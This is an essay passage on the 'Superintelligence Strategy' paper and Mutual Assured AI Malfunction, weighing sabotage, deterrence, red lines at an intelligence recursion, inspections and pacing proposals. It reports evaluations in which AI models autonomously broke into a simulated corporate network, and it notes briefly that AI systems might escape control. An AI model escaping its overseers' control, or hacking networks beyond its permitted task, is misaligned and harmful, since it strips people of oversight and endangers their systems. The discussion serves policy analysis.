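Cyberattacks have become much easier to mount since *Superintelligence Strategy* was published. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke into the network. Until April, no model had beaten even AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

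The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. Real products were also harder to attack. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on actual software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of those in the top "elite" category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

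After breaking in, an intruder would still have to do damage that the developers could not quickly undo, and neither test measured that. The project's defenders could also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. "Superintelligence Strategy" attributes the attacker's advantage against critical infrastructure partly to software left unpatched for years, and acknowledges that frequently updated software can be more resilient. A well-run AI project could update its software that often. The 2026 results make spying and covert sabotage look easier than they did when the paper came out, but they do little to counter Abecassis's argument about restarting.

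Datacenters have also been physically attacked. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services in the region. Those were ordinary commercial buildings within easy reach of Iran, in a war that had already begun. To hit a compound in the American desert in peacetime, China would have to smuggle weapons into the United States or fire missiles across the Pacific, and Washington might mistake the missiles for a nuclear attack.

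## How the argument leads to deterrence, and whether deterrence holds

The case against the project starts from the point that rivals can find and damage a large AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to base a policy on this weakness. If China can disable an American bid for superintelligence and the United States can disable a Chinese one, neither has to race or strike early, because each can wait and still stop the other in time. Both states then have a reason to leave their projects exposed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

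The case for MAIM requires more than the case against the project does. Someone could agree that China would sabotage a crash program and conclude only that the United States should skip the program and quietly protect its datacenters. The case for MAIM also depends on the threat of sabotage making states hold back, and on exposed projects being safer than protected ones.

### What states would do under MAIM

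States would first make clear to each other how they would respond to a dangerous project. "Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the attacks described earlier into an escalation ladder, from spying to missile strikes and wider hostilities. If both sides know the ladder, the victim of a cyberattack on a datacenter can read it as a warning about AI rather than the start of a war. States would also build datacenters far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill few people.

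States would also refrain from hardening their projects. This follows the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed open to retaliation. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the paper, adds that a state could enforce this restraint alone by threatening to maim any project that starts building a large underground datacenter. A protected American project would need years of digging, which could then provoke an attack before anyone had trained a model there.

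The treaty is an awkward precedent because it lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defenses. The paper also recommends protecting datacenters from thieves and terrorists, but the same protection would hinder spies and saboteurs from rival states. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and stop it without missiles.

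The threat of sabotage is also meant to persuade states to accept inspections, so that their rivals need not rely on spies or risk attacking a datacenter that only runs chatbots. The authors hope that AI could do some of the inspecting. It might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complies, which would protect the project's secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. If humanity eventually attempts an intelligence recursion, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that it be slow and under multilateral supervision.

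### Prediction and recommendation

In arguing against a Manhattan Project, "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage it. Under MAIM, sabotage is a threat, and the policy works best if nobody ever has to carry it out. The paper's wording varies between the two ideas. In the summary released at its launch, states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while in the preprint they "may threaten to sabotage" them. The launch wording better supports the case against the project, since a threat that China never carried out would leave the project intact.

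An early reader complained that the authors present things they want as inevitable while also arguing for them, as if trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Wildeford and Delaney also could not tell whether the paper describes how states will behave or how they should. The commenter who defends the paper concedes that this "could have been clearer". In the commenter's interpretation, the paper predicts that AI projects are now vulnerable and that rivals have reason to exploit this, and it recommends preserving that vulnerability as technology changes, for instance by keeping computing centralized even after developers no longer need it to be.

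The complaint is fair. If MAIM were simply where the world was heading, states would not need advice against hardening.

Delaney separates the two and estimates the probability of the prediction. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

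The case against the project requires only that China attack effectively, whether or not the United States then gives in. On Delaney's figures, the relevant probability is therefore 42% (0.7 × 0.6), not 25%. The 42% includes a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States presses on, which is the escalation the paper warns about. These figures are one researcher's guesses about American AI development in general. A declared government bid for monopoly would presumably raise both the 0.7 and the 0.6.

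### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state responds after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it has to act before a rival gets superintelligence, because a rival that already had it might be impossible to stop. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable and doubt that AI shares any of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
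|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, with no equivalent moment |
| Each side can see missiles coming | States might hide projects, and outsiders struggle to judge the danger |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI attacks could be hard to trace |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether this would hold |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
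| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI systems might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet think this way |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, since preventive sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. This answers the objections about tracing attacks and about weapons surviving a first strike. The possibility of losing control of AI also supports their case, since it gives rivals another reason to intervene.

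The other four points remain. A rival still has to know when to act, see the project clearly enough, and succeed, and the builder has to expect all this. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow in their reply. They want early attacks to communicate a rival's "rising discomfort", but covert sabotage communicates nothing if the builders mistake it for a failed training run. If the builders detect the sabotage but cannot tell who did it, they don't know whose demands to meet.

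Mazarr raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides stand ready to strike first, and peace depends on neither deciding to do so.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The strongest objection to the case against the project came within days of the paper's release. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, examined MAIM as a way for the United States and China to compete safely. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state's loss from halting AI development would be "essentially the same" as its loss from a maiming attack, because the program ends either way. A state that expects sabotage therefore has little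 reason not to go ahead with its program.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the United States, an attempt to build it costs 10, and sabotage would stop the attempt 80% of the time. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and the value of not trying is 0, so the United States would try. It would do better not to try only if sabotage worked more than 90% of the time.

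This is the weakness of deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment adds harm beyond the failure. If every successful act of sabotage also did damage worth 15 elsewhere, trying would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2, and the United States would hold back. David Abecassis of MIRI expects MAIM to move toward punishment. Because sabotage probably only delays a project, he thinks the threat would have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

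An advocate of the project could therefore accept everything the paper says about Chinese sabotage and still want to go ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a race. Besides making a rival bear the cost of hardening its project, they want states to direct the threat of sabotage at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a determined rival chooses safer ones. A rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what those steps are, but punishment is the obvious candidate if sabotage has already failed.

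The point about risky methods suggests a better answer than the one they give. Rehman and colleagues compare an attack with halting AI development altogether, whereas MAIM requires a state to give up only its most dangerous projects. A company that forgoes a recursion keeps its customers, models and datacenters, and it could lose all of them in an attack. This answer is weaker for a crash program, which has no customers and exists only to reach superintelligence. If the United States tried and failed, it would lose the money, the chips and researchers it had taken from the rest of the industry, and possibly the peace. Those losses may well make the project a bad bet, but the paper doesn't weigh them against what success would bring.

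Abecassis argues in MAIM's favor that governments are often risk-averse, so leaders might refuse a gamble that would probably waste a huge investment, even if its expected value were positive. But he also thinks fear of a rival could push them to take it.

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for dominance instead. That may be true of the project in "Superintelligence Strategy", whose stated aim is a monopoly. But if a project were less open about its aims, the saboteur would usually have to decide alone, on incomplete intelligence, whether it was a bid for dominance. Mazarr repeats a warning he made with colleagues that such a standoff could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

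Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that a race would give states a motive to attack either way. However, under MAIM, states are also meant to prepare their attacks in advance and leave their own projects exposed, and any danger this adds would be due to MAIM.

### A red line at recursion

The paper's main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis tests it against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

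1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The other side can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is credibly able to carry out its threat.
5. It is credibly willing to.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the builder hopes to gain.
7. The builder responds to costs and benefits.

The doubts about sabotage and fear of retaliation concern a state's ability and will to carry out its threat, and the RAND objection concerns cost. Abecassis thinks the biggest problem is the red line.

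He worries that a recursion could run too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would be enough time for a single attack, but it might not be enough for a state that escalated one step at a time and waited for a response after each.

Monitoring is harder. A model that gets better at programming generally also gets better at AI research, so a developer can approach the line without intending to. Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. A state could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

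Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones. Nobody knows exactly what one would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. But NATO can track the aircraft. A state can leave its threshold vague if it can see what its rival is doing, and it may not be able to see what a rival is doing with AI.

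Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to maim any project that crosses the line, but they can't make that threat convincingly until inspections let them see whether a project has crossed it. They could threaten other assets instead, but he regards that as a kind of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

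Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with spying and add verification later. Even a rough picture of a rival's work might let a state threaten the rival into accepting a first, limited inspection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes that states can observe each other's progress as reliably as this requires. If the Harrises are right that China has penetrated every leading American lab, Beijing may already see enough to make threats, but Washington may not have similar access in China.

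### Where the line would fall in 2026

Recent figures on automated research show how gradually AI development can approach a recursion. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the main estimate, that Claude leads 26% of this work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, gives that figure for August and a figure below 1% for February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

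A recursion means fully autonomous research, so Anthropic had not begun one in August, though it had come much closer in six months. A rival that waited for full autonomy would be acting at the last moment. The builder could also keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that its research was fully autonomous.

An earlier line would be arbitrary and hard to observe. Suppose China had decided to act once AI led 10% of the research at any American lab. Anthropic would have crossed that line between February and August, and the public would have learned of it in September. The measurement is also open to dispute, because Claude models researched how the company did each task and other Claude models rated how automated it was.

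A red line based on the speed of AI progress would be closer to what rivals fear, because a lab might automate much of its work without pulling ahead. But that speed would become clear only after some months of results, and by then a fast recursion might be well advanced.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in datacenters. Satellites and trade records could reveal both, so this line would be the easiest to monitor. It would also forbid much of what AI companies already do, and Abecassis accepts that the world would have to wait for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want ordinary AI development to continue, so they have to draw a line that is harder to monitor.

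### Rejecting the race without threatening sabotage

Other critics of a crash race want to avoid maiming attacks. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would also keep up in AI, watch the other closely, and make its society and AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI systems, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM. He still relies on a threat, but to retaliate for an attack rather than to sabotage research.

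His plan depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly, through many small steps, so that no side gains a decisive advantage all at once. If an intelligence recursion suddenly put one project far ahead, a pledge not to preempt would be hard to keep, and hardening would have made that project more difficult to stop.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also relies on resilience, along with new ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Because it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, it needs no threat of sabotage, but it leaves the danger of losing control of a recursion largely to other policies.

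Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would slow the recursion directly, with a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes this as one of his principles for American legislation on frontier AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted as an experiment.

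Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that a recursion might take six generations of models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days, while the legal proposal would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

A waiting period of any length sets a clearer line than a share of research does, because an inspector would only have to establish when training ended and when the company first used the model for research. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, so at least one developer has offered inspection without a foreign threat. But a law for companies might not bind a government project, and China's government might not accept the findings of American evaluators.

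The plan also does not bind China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer such an agreement to both racing and deterrence. They begin with the payoffs that advocates of a race seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both states hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should always race. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for racing together to 1, because a race is dangerous and they doubt that the winner could dominate. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race against one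 that races, so each needs assurance that the other will hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give deterrence a limited role. Threats of sabotage might give researchers time to work on safety, but better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers build AI without huge datacenters, leaving rivals fewer targets to sabotage. They can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

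Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some means to "detect and deny violations", and they think the threat of sabotage is the most readily available one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think an agreement needs strong enforcement. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline, but acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist for anything stronger.
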